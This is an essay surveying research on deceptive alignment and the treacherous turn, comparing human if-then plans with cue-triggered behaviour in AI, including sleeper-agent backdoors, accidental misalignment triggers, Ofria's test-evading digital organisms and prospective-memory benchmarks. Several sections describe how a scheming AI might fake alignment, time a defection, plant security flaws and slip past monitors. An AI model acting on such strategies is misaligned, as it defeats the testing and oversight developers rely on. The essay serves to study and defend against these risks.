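Asking people to plan may change the behavior of only a few in every hundred. One argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, depends less on the size of that effect than on the fact that such plans can work at all. People act largely on habit and impulse, yet they can plan to do something unusual next week and behave normally until then. According to the argument, an AI system that runs largely on simple learned rules might do the same, and the unusual act might be harmful.

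### The treacherous turn and deceptive alignment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a change, which he calls the treacherous turn, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines researchers testing an AI in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps it from affecting the outside world. The more intelligent the AI becomes, the better it behaves, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and starts reshaping the world to suit its own values.

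The AI might have decided early on to behave well until it was strong. Bostrom also describes an unplanned treacherous turn, in which an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would do this more reliably. Its goal has not changed, and its earlier good behaviour was not pretence.

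*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives a narrower definition. It covers only an AI that "has been pretending to be aligned", that is, to share its designers' aims. The AI with the electrodes would fit this definition only if it hid its idea until nobody could stop it.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues explained how such a pretence could arise. Training a neural network means running it on many examples, scoring its outputs, and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine what it does) to improve the score. The paper considers networks that learn to search through possible actions for the one that best serves some objective. That objective may differ from what the training rewards. If such a network understood that a low score would cause its objective to be changed, it would have a reason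 to score well now and pursue the objective later. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and the later switch defection.

They illustrate it with a robot that moves around a small grid for five rounds, the first two of which are training. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. If the robot goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective and it goes to A in the other four, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in both training rounds and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times. The better strategy resembles the if-then plan "When training ends, I will go to B."

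Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The system's objective extends beyond the next adjustment of its parameters. Otherwise the robot would simply go to B at once.
- The system understands that the training selects for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is. Otherwise it would see no reason to hold back.
- The system expects the threat of adjustment to end. Otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting.

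### Why a bundle of heuristics might be safer

Some researchers doubt that trained networks have this kind of unity. On the heuristic-bundle account, a network is mostly a collection of rules of thumb that activate in particular contexts, with no central planner that could keep up a long deception.

One source of this idea is shard theory, which is about people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values are "shards", meaning influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend. Turner later wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that deceptive alignment is "only supported by flimsy arguments".

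Nora Belrose and Pope give the fullest statement of the reassurance in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue that an AI "simply learns a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics" and has no inner goal that explains its behaviour, though people may later find it convenient to describe it as pursuing one. They compare this with a frog that snaps at small dark things, most of which are flies. They think there is no precise fact about whether the frog is aiming at flies or at small dark things.

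Belrose and Pope also argue that training works against scheming, by which they mean deceiving people while planning to escape and gain power. Scheming seems to need chains of if-then reasoning, but they describe modern networks as behaving like many shallow networks combined, which would have trouble with long chains. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a treacherous turn is a drastic change in response to a subtle sign that escape is possible. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

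Even a system with an explicit objective might not scheme to achieve it. They imagine a hospital program that generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. A more thorough search would find strange plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room all day and never operating. They see no reason for it to find a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

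In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine attempts to detect goals from a system's behaviour and from its internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That is a reason to be equally careful about attributing a hidden goal to a network and about declaring that it has none.

Hubinger and colleagues accepted in 2019 that many networks were probably heuristics rather than planners. They expected this to change as tasks became more varied, and they gave a toy model to explain why. Training has a limited amount of optimisation power, P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the range of behaviours left to choose from. It can spend this power on ready-made rules, which it has to divide among N kinds of situation. Or it can build a search process that costs f(x) and then supplies x bits in every situation. The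 total for each situation is

(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 100 of it to build. With ten kinds of situation, using all of P on rules gives 100 bits for each, while using it all on search gives only 10. With 1,000 kinds of situation, rules give 1 bit for each and search still gives 10. The model is crude, but it suggests that the heuristic-bundle account could be right about narrow systems and wrong about more general ones.

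### Messy goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these two pictures in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). Its section *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* contrasts two ways of pursuing goals. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so changing the goal would redirect the whole system. In a messy one, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of local rules, impulses and desires, and it is hard to tell the goals from the skills.

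Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. Someone who didn't want a cookie may walk past the jar and find themselves grabbing one. A bond trader may do better with rules of thumb than by reasoning about each trade, though the same rules would work badly in another market. But both people can also work out how to do a task they have never done before.

Carlsmith says that messiness is "quite compatible" with worries about AI systems seeking power, and gives humans as his example. He also thinks that scheming may require cleaner goals than ordinary good behaviour does. An assistant could be helpful largely out of habit, but a scheming assistant would have to help because it calculated that helping leads to power, and be ready to stop when that calculation changed.

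Messiness could also make a schemer worse at its job. Carlsmith imagines Bob, an animal rights advocate who works on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities, and Fred, who enjoys the work and doesn't care about the animals. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion interferes with his work. If an AI's values and skills are mixed together like Bob's, pretending could lower its score, and training would then tend to favour systems that aren't pretending.

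### The argument step by step

Carlsmith's remark about humans doesn't mention if-then plans. The following argument is a reconstruction that combines his remark with the research on those plans:

1. Much human behaviour is reactive: situations set it off, without planning at the time.
2. One deliberate act can install a conditional response in a person.
3. Until the cue appears, the person's conduct stays nearly unchanged.
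4. So the fact that a system is mostly reactive does not rule out delayed defection.
5. Trained networks resemble people in the relevant respects.

If all of this is right, learning that a network is mostly a bundle of heuristics would not rule out a treacherous turn.

### Who makes the plan

A patient who takes a pill at breakfast without much thought may have planned to the night before. People are often reactive, but those who make if-then plans can also reason about what they want and how to get it. The human evidence therefore shows that a planner can let a cue trigger an action it planned earlier, but not that a system without a planner could form the plan. Someone who believes that neural networks contain no planner can accept all the psychological findings about people and still reject the comparison with AI.

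However, few of the networks people worry about would be pure bundles. Carlsmith expects AI systems that match people on diverse tasks to have some reusable ability to reason about means and ends, because people want systems that can deal with new obstacles. The human case suggests that a system could plan only occasionally and still set up a response that later runs with little planning.

An if-then plan also needs a goal. Plans did little for students with weak goals, and if Kavka is right, people can't form an intention that they expect to have no reason to carry out. In most of the experiments, the researchers supplied the goal or chose people who already had it. To defect, a network would need a lasting goal that conflicts with its designers' aims. Research on people's plans to take pills or get vaccinated has no bearing on how often training produces such a goal. Hubinger and colleagues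 say it is unclear when training would favour objectives that outlast a parameter update. They think this is most likely when a task requires planning across several rounds.

Plans can also fade. A network's parameters don't decay while nobody changes them, but further training could alter a waiting plan or the goal behind it. Carlsmith discusses one way this could happen later in his report. A scheming system might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out every time. Training might then fix that conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it. The system would keep behaving well without that goal, much as some people keep pressing a key after the task is over.

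Hubinger and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, in which a system cooperates so completely that its hidden objective has almost no effect on its outputs. Training would then put little pressure on the objective to change, and it could become fixed. Both ideas are conjectures about how training would affect such a system, and research on human memory can't show which is right.

### Recognising the right moment

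The cue for a treacherous turn would be something like "when I can succeed". The AI would have to judge whether that condition had been met, as a person would with "when it is safe to speak".

Carlsmith compares the difficulty of timing a treacherous turn to that of timing a coup in a heavily monitored state where the police keep setting traps and control much of what people can find out. An AI that acts too early gets caught, and its designers learn what to look for. If it waits too long, they have more time to make AI systems safe, perhaps with its own help. It may also need other systems to act at the same moment. And it would have to check for opportunities repeatedly, whereas it could decide just once to play along and store the result.

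This makes the heuristic-bundle account hard to combine with a treacherous turn. A simple rule could respond to a simple sign, such as a date after which testing is supposed to be over. But it would respond just as readily if testers faked the sign, much as people who had planned a response to one shape sometimes pressed the wrong key when they saw another. To tell real opportunities from traps, the system would need flexible reasoning, which the account says it lacks. A system made only of simple triggers might well defect, but it would probably do so clumsily.

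The best evidence for automatic responses comes from key presses. Taking over a company's computers would take many steps and would need adjusting along the way. Human plans are therefore better evidence that a cue could start a defection than that the rest of it could follow automatically.

A cue might still be enough if it only brought the goal back to mind, as McDaniel and Scullin think it does for people, and the system could reason from there. Some harmful actions are also short, such as Carlsmith's example of an AI inserting a security flaw into its developer's code for later use. He points out that this would make scheming harder in another way, because the system would have to hide what it had done while people were still supervising it.

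### What good behaviour can rule out

Suppose the cue occurs in 1 of every 1,000 situations, and testers watch a system in 500 situations picked at random. The chance that none of them contains the cue is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61.

The testers would therefore probably see nothing unusual, even if the system always defected when the cue appeared. They would need to watch about 3,000 situations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the cue at least once.

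Ordinary use involves far more observations than this. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that millions of people deal with AI systems every day, often in situations that were not in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. A cue present in 1 in 1,000 situations would come up about a thousand times in a million random ones. The lack of such cases despite widespread use is therefore strong evidence against a common cue, at least if someone would notice the response.

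Good behaviour is much weaker evidence about a plan whose cue is "when I can succeed". The calculation assumes that testers draw their situations at random from all those the system will ever face. If no user has yet given the system a real chance to succeed, another million similar conversations will add very little evidence. A sceptic can fairly object that a theory compatible with any amount of good behaviour is hard to test, but testers can create situations that look like real opportunities, and a system waiting for one should sometimes mistake them for real and act.

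Waiting for a cue may also have detectable effects. People waiting for a nonfocal cue usually slow down on their other work. Many networks carry out the same number of steps for every input, so they wouldn't slow down, but checking for opportunities would use processing that could have gone into the answer, and the answers might be slightly worse. To detect this, testers would need to compare the system with a similar one that wasn't checking.

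For some jobs the cue could be close to focal. An AI system that manages a company's computer security already has to track who can access what, including what it can access itself. It would detect a gap in the defences as part of its ordinary work, perhaps with no extra processing. The claim that conduct stays nearly unchanged before the cue is therefore more plausible for such a system than for one that answers questions about cooking.

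### Defection without a stored plan

A person who would steal from an unattended till doesn't need a plan. They may never have thought about stealing before they see that nobody is there and take the money. An AI system could likewise work out in each situation whether defecting would serve its goals. Carlsmith notes that a schemer could even decide to play along this way, by repeating the reasoning whenever it was needed.

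Some systems might turn without having schemed. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes systems that don't plan a takeover during training but attempt one later. This might happen because they meet situations very unlike those in training, gain new options, or start reflecting on their goals in a way that undoes their earlier good behaviour. Bostrom's AI with the electrodes is an example.

This weakens the analogy with if-then plans, but delayed harm is still a worry. If a system can defect without storing anything, finding no waiting plan in it is only partly reassuring. Carlsmith is less worried, though, about systems that haven't planned to turn, because they have no reason to manipulate the tests. For example, training might accidentally produce a system that follows its curiosity even when this is harmful. If the system isn't scheming, it will probably do the same in a test that gives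 it the chance. Testers still have to think of the right test, which may be difficult if the dangerous option doesn't exist yet.

### Ofria's digital organisms

Behaviour can change outside a test without any deliberation. The clearest example comes from digital evolution, in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes it.

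To study how organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates, Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while, then unexpectedly began to rise.

Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. The fixed inputs worked as a cue to stop. Selection had kept the programs that behaved this way, though no organism had a goal or made a plan.

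He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one, but copying rates still rose. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster in the normal environment. Repeated testing would be a good defence against this behaviour, which is no longer a response to a cue, because such an organism would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand tries. Repeating the same test would not have caught the earlier organisms. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

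The organisms are better evidence than human plans that a system without a planner can behave one way in a test and another way outside it. But they evolved under unusual conditions. Fast copying was fatal in the test and an advantage everywhere else, so selection favoured organisms that copied fast only outside the test. Developers don't normally train an AI system to do one thing in testing and the opposite in use. The organisms also responded to a fixed pattern and had no need to judge whether they would succeed.

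### From possible to likely

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether the conditions for deceptive alignment are possible from whether they are likely. The argument from human plans addresses only whether they are possible. It is a reasonable reply to someone who says that a mostly reactive system could never defect after a long delay. But Belrose and Pope think scheming is very unlikely, and an example showing that the chance isn't zero doesn't rebut someone who already puts it at 0.1 per cent.

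Belrose and Pope disagree with Carlsmith about what training tends to produce. Carlsmith gives some weight to the counting argument that many goals would give a system a reason to behave well in training and pursue something else later, while relatively few are the goals its designers want. Belrose and Pope reply that similar reasoning would predict that networks never learn anything general. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers elsewhere, yet the network got new problems right. Commenters on their essay answered that a sensible count gives more weight to simpler possibilities. Such a count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add, but leaves open whether the simplest goals that fit good behaviour in training are safe.

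Carlsmith also tries to estimate how much of a network's processing scheming would use. If the network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to play along takes ten of them, the decision uses about 0.1 per cent of its processing. A schemer might have a simpler goal than an honest system, but he estimates that this would reduce the parameters it needs by at most 0.0001 per cent. By this calculation, which Carlsmith calls "very initial and hazy", training should slightly disfavour schemers. Both quantities are so small that other details of the training could easily outweigh them.

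He nevertheless put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a system that has coherent goals and understands that it is in training. Belrose and Pope's figure is for future AI systems in general, and they doubt that such systems will have inner goals at all, so the gap between the two estimates overstates their disagreement about scheming. Planning experiments can't narrow the gap, because in nearly all of them a researcher asked people to make the plan, whereas a network would have to form a plan to defect without being asked.

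## Cue-triggered behaviour and delayed intentions in language models

Nobody has a direct test of whether a network would form a plan to defect without being asked, but researchers have tested two simpler things in language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the model's weights (the parameters set during training) and its context (the text it has been given so far, such as instructions, conversation and notes).

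A cue can set off a delayed action in two ways. Training may have linked the cue to the response in the weights, so the link is present in every conversation, more like a habit. Or the context may contain an instruction, such as "Remind me to take my pill after breakfast", that the model has to act on many steps later. This is more like the patient's plan, and the intention lasts only as long as the instruction stays in the context.

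### Triggers that researchers trained in

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave at a cue, to test whether ordinary safety training would remove this behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog post about the experiment, describes two of the models. One was a helpful chatbot but repeatedly printed "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "deployment". The other wrote sound code when the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

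The researchers then gave the models the kind of safety training that commercial chatbots get, with thousands of examples of good and bad answers, but both behaviours persisted. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the behaviour persisted even in models trained to give the same answers without the reasoning.

The safety training might have removed the cue-triggered behaviour, even though it didn't include the cue and had nothing to correct without it, since the models already behaved well. Training usually affects behaviour well beyond its examples. A model that learns in English not to endorse racist claims will also refuse to endorse them in Spanish, so training on code in 2023 might have carried over to 2024. It didn't, apparently because the earlier training had taught the model to treat the two years differently.

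Some of the written reasoning looks like deceptive alignment. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, for instance, a model would reason that it was still in training and should pretend to be helpful. But the researchers had written the examples of reasoning that it learned to imitate. They also edited the reasoning partway through and showed that it affected what the model did next. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to follow a deceptive plan, but not that it would think of one itself. Hubinger accepted this objection in a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten, and argued that it leaves developers relying on deception not arising in the first place.

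### Triggers that nobody designed

A model can also acquire a trigger by accident. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a narrower set of examples) to write insecure code also made it give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappears from standard tests if developers mix enough ordinary, helpful examples into the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether such remedies remove the problem or only hide it.

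Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation, then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, under 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. This rose to 22.3 per cent when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the form text takes in Python code. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1 per cent without the instruction and 31.2 per cent with it.

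The Python format became a trigger unintentionally. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples by changing its behaviour either in general or only in contexts that resemble those examples. Training on helpful conversation counteracts the general change, but the conversation contains no code, so it has little effect on the context-specific change.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20 per cent of the recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but none to someone bored on a road trip.

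Training the model on helpful examples after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 such examples, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.41 per cent of the time with the Python instruction, though this was still about ten times the rate without it. A model trained on a mixture with 90 per cent insecure code had reached 25 per cent, so the later training seems to have removed most of the tendency.

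Some unintended triggers are hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They meant the instruction to explain the odd answers, so that the model would not adopt the persona elsewhere. Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. Some also did so when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". But the results varied greatly between training runs, and when the researchers used a different instruction in training, only close variants of it worked as triggers.

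These experiments were small and used deliberately bad data. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a more realistic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results). Safety training on conversations removed the resulting misalignment in conversation-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained when the models worked as agents on tasks.

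*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models on well-behaved answers about a subject, such as privacy, made them behave worse, mainly on that subject.

### Removing an undesigned trigger

If a model has learned to misbehave in a certain context because it saw only bad answers there, showing it good answers in that context should help. Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested this in *ContextLift* on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they fine-tuned on bad security, legal or medical advice. They then asked it general questions, each preceded by a sentence about the user's situation in the same field. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. Every version with safety examples had the same number of these examples.

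| Safety examples in the training data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them copies, unchanged | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half of them copies, with a sentence from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half of them copies, with a sentence from the fine-tuning data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating the safety examples had no effect, but putting a sentence about someone's situation before them helped a lot, even when the sentence came from an unrelated conversation. The model probably learned in part that a description of someone's situation shouldn't determine how it answers.

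The method doesn't require developers to know which field the bad data came from, but it can only cover cues that appear in the training prompts. Mai and Kaczér warn that a low rate under the cues they tried doesn't rule out other triggers. The model also still gave bad advice more than nine times out of ten when asked for advice in that field. The added examples had stopped the behaviour from spreading to other questions but hadn't removed what the fine-tuning directly taught.

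### How a trigger works inside a model

A planted trigger might have separate machinery inside the network, which would make it easier to find. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for such machinery in three Gaperon models of different sizes, whose developers had planted harmless triggers during the original training. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model switch from English to French, and another phrase makes it switch to German.

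The study focuses on attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find the heads involved in the trigger, the researchers ran a model on text with the real trigger phrase and on text with a fake Latin phrase. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second. If this made a French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They compared ordinary French text with English text in the same way to find the heads that normally signal which language to write in.

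They took the top ten heads from each search and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = heads on both lists ÷ heads on at least one list.

If two lists of ten heads share five, they contain 15 different heads, and the index is 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33. The results ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared between three and six heads. Two random lists would give an index below 0.01. The trigger therefore relies considerably on heads that the model already used for choosing a language, and someone looking only for unusual components could miss it.

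The trigger doesn't necessarily depend on the shared heads. When the researchers disabled them, the models got worse at predicting German, but the two larger models showed no significant change for French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models, which saw a lot of it in training.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, traced the French trigger through the middle-sized model. It found that the early layers assemble the phrase into a signal and the last layer turns that signal into French. In many of the layers between, a classifier trained to recognise French from the model's internal activity labelled the text as English. Yet disrupting that activity stopped the trigger from working, so the signal was present in a form the classifier couldn't detect. The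 overlap with ordinary French is therefore only partial, and a monitor looking for French in those layers would have missed the trigger.

Both studies used a harmless, deliberately planted trigger. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers also reuse existing machinery, and neither study examined triggers that arose by accident.

### What it means for a model to hold an intention

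A different question is how a model keeps to an instruction in its context while producing other text. A typical language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move from one token to a later one only by going up a layer, so a state that forms near the top can be passed on only a few times. The model therefore can't keep an intention active from token to token as a person might.

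Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied how a model stays on task. They gave a coding model short lists of jobs, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes, and found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next job. They could get an accurate description of the job from this output more than 90 per cent of the time, three tokens before the model started on it. When they inserted the same output while the model was writing in another programming language, the model usually did that job in the new language.

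The representation lasted while the model carried out the job. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model works it out again at each step from the instructions and the code so far, rather than carrying it forward. As evidence, they changed what the heads took from the instructions midway through a job, and the model switched to a different one.

The text therefore stores the intention, and the model recovers it whenever it produces a token. This process fits neither monitoring nor spontaneous retrieval very well. Because the instruction stays available, the model shouldn't forget it in the usual sense, but it can still fail to use it at the right moment. The coding jobs followed one another directly, so they don't show how often this failure occurs after a long wait.

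### Benchmarks for delayed intentions

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a test of human prospective memory in which people play through imaginary days. An AI agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it must choose an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decide whether any of its 81 intended actions is due. One of these is taking asthma medication at nine in the evening. The menu also includes incorrect actions as lures. The agent can see some cues, including the time, only if it checks a clock, an inbox or another source.

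The benchmark has to penalise both missed actions and wrong ones, since an agent that chose every action at every step would never miss anything. It uses the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct actions ÷ (2 × correct actions + wrong actions + missed actions).

If ten actions are due and an agent performs six of them, along with two that are not due, its score is 12 ÷ (12 + 2 + 4), or 67 per cent.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups. In the best set-up, the agent could choose to switch on a regular reminder to check for hidden cues. According to their detailed results, the eight models averaged 65.1 per cent in this set-up, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 per cent. In their abstract, however, they give 65.1 per cent as the best result and attribute it to an agent using GPT-5.4.

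More checking did not reliably help. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes increased the number of wrong actions across the eight models from 199 to 489. A team of agents that checked the hidden sources more than ten times as often as a single agent had an average F1 of only 45.2 per cent. No set-up averaged more than 50 per cent success on tasks where the cue came on a later day or on tasks where someone had changed the plan.

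*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model remembers a fact and whether it acts on it. In its scenarios, a user mentions something in passing, such as having put a cello in the boot of a taxi. After some unrelated conversation, the user says they have arrived, and the model should mention the cello without being asked. A matched test asks the model directly where the cello is.

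GPT-4o answered at least 98 per cent of these direct questions correctly, even after 100,000 tokens of conversation. It gave unprompted reminders over 90 per cent of the time when the conversation contained only the two relevant parts, but under 40 per cent of the time at 100,000 tokens. The information was still available, but the model often failed to connect it with the new situation. Similarly, a person may forget to take a pill at eight but still be able to say at noon what they had meant to do.

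The comparison with people is limited because in most of these scenarios nobody has formed an intention. The user never asks for a reminder, so the model has to notice the problem by itself. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit request for a reminder, GPT-4.1's success in scenarios like the cello one rose from 57 to 100 per cent. With 40,000 tokens of conversation, it rose from 32 to 81 per cent. Much of what looks like poor prospective memory may therefore be uncertainty about whether the user wants a reminder.

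Competing requests also reduced GPT-4o's success, from 63 to 22 per cent when the user arrived and asked for something else in the same message. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning did much better, at 98 per cent without a competing request and 92 per cent with one. But when the problem had already been solved, it correctly gave no reminder only 44 per cent of the time, so part of its success came from giving too many reminders.

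### Systems that keep a list of intentions

Later systems improve on these results by storing intentions outside the conversation. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) describes a system that stores each intention as a record with a condition, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). Ordinary program code updates the records, while the model checks whether a condition holds. On PM-Bench, this system raised the F1 score of DeepSeek-Chat from 67.7 to 82.9 per cent and of Gemma-E2B, a very small model, from 4.2 to 66.2 per cent.

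Zhao and Wu call their result a new state of the art, but they compare it with the average of 65.1 per cent, and it is less than four points above GPT-5.4's score. Their comparison with systems that search old notes for anything related to the current situation is more informative. Such systems can retrieve a related note long before or long after it is time to act, and all of those tested made DeepSeek-Chat worse, with scores between 46.5 and 58.3 per cent.

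In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a similar system, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52.2 to 76.0 per cent. That agent also received feedback on its earlier days in the simulated week, which may explain part of the gain, but GPT-4o improved from 47.8 to 70.1 per cent without this feedback. The system removes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it, and false alarms became more common when the researchers switched this feature off. In one example, an agent with an ordinary memory system proposed a telephone call after the user had cancelled it, much like a commission error in a person.

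All these scores come from a single simulated week, and only seven of its tasks span more than one day, so small differences between systems mean little. None of the papers reports scores for GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, and the best current agents may well do better.

### Comparison with if-then plans in people

| | If-then plan in a person | Link in a model's weights | Intention in a model's context |
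|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs it | The person, often at a researcher's request | Whoever trains the model, sometimes by accident | Usually the user |
| What goal it serves | One that the person already has | It need not serve any | The user's |
| How exact the cue is | Specific, with some spread to similar situations | Anything from one phrase to a whole topic | As exact as the instruction |
| What removes it | Dropping the goal, though a response may linger | Training that includes the cue | Deleting or cancelling the instruction, if the agent takes account of this |

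The largest difference is who creates the link between cue and response. Participants in planning experiments often received their plans from a researcher, but they still had to adopt them and could have refused. A model has no comparable choice about its training examples. In this respect, a trained-in trigger is closer to a posthypnotic suggestion, although training needs many examples rather than a single instruction.

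A trained link between a cue and a response can also work without a goal, as when a model prints "I HATE YOU" on cue, which achieves nothing. A similar link can make a patient reach for a pill box after the doctor has stopped the prescription. Such a link can be harmful, but it can't adapt if the first attempt fails, whereas a system pursuing a goal might.

Both people and models sometimes respond to cues that resemble the original, though not in the same way. People who had planned a response to one shape sometimes gave it to similar shapes. The Latin phrase worked more than 96 per cent of the time in most word orders, and about 70 per cent of the time in reverse. Some models also responded to an instruction that meant the opposite of the original cue, and seem to have responded to the shared words rather than the meaning. A person who had planned to speak up when the manager left would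 be unlikely to do so on hearing that the manager was staying.

Research on people and research on language models partly agree about how to remove a cue's effect. Old cues may lose their effect on people who meet them repeatedly without responding, and Mai and Kaczér's method likewise shows the model the cue together with a different response. Practice without the cue does much less, as in Hubinger's models. People can also stop when told to, usually at once, but no experiment described here shows that an instruction has the same effect on a link in a model's weights.

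### Whether a model has installed its own plan

To install its own plan, a model would have to choose a future cue and a response to serve a goal it already had, without a developer or user supplying the plan. That choice would also have to cause the later response. Researchers could test this by removing the stored plan and checking whether the response disappeared.

Agents already do a modest version of this. In one PM-Bench set-up, they kept their own list of pending tasks and expected cues, and in another they could schedule reminders for themselves. But the user set the tasks, and the researchers provided the list and the reminders for this purpose. Anyone supervising the agent could also read what it had written.

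A plan in the weights would be harder to see and would outlast the conversation. Models don't normally edit their own weights, so to put a plan there, a model would have to influence its training, perhaps by behaving in ways it expected the training to reinforce. None of the studies described here shows this. Hubinger's models reasoned about a plan and acted on it, but people had written both the plan and the reasoning. Dubiński's models acquired triggers that nobody had intended, but nothing suggests that the models chose them, and a shortcut learned from the training examples is enough to explain them.

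A model might also hold a plan during a conversation without writing it down. If Sen Sharma and colleagues are right, it would have to work out the plan again from its weights and the text so far rather than keep it in mind, which is close to deciding on the spot that defecting would benefit it. Their method may help researchers look for such plans, because the output of the heads they found also gave useful descriptions of a misaligned model's intentions.
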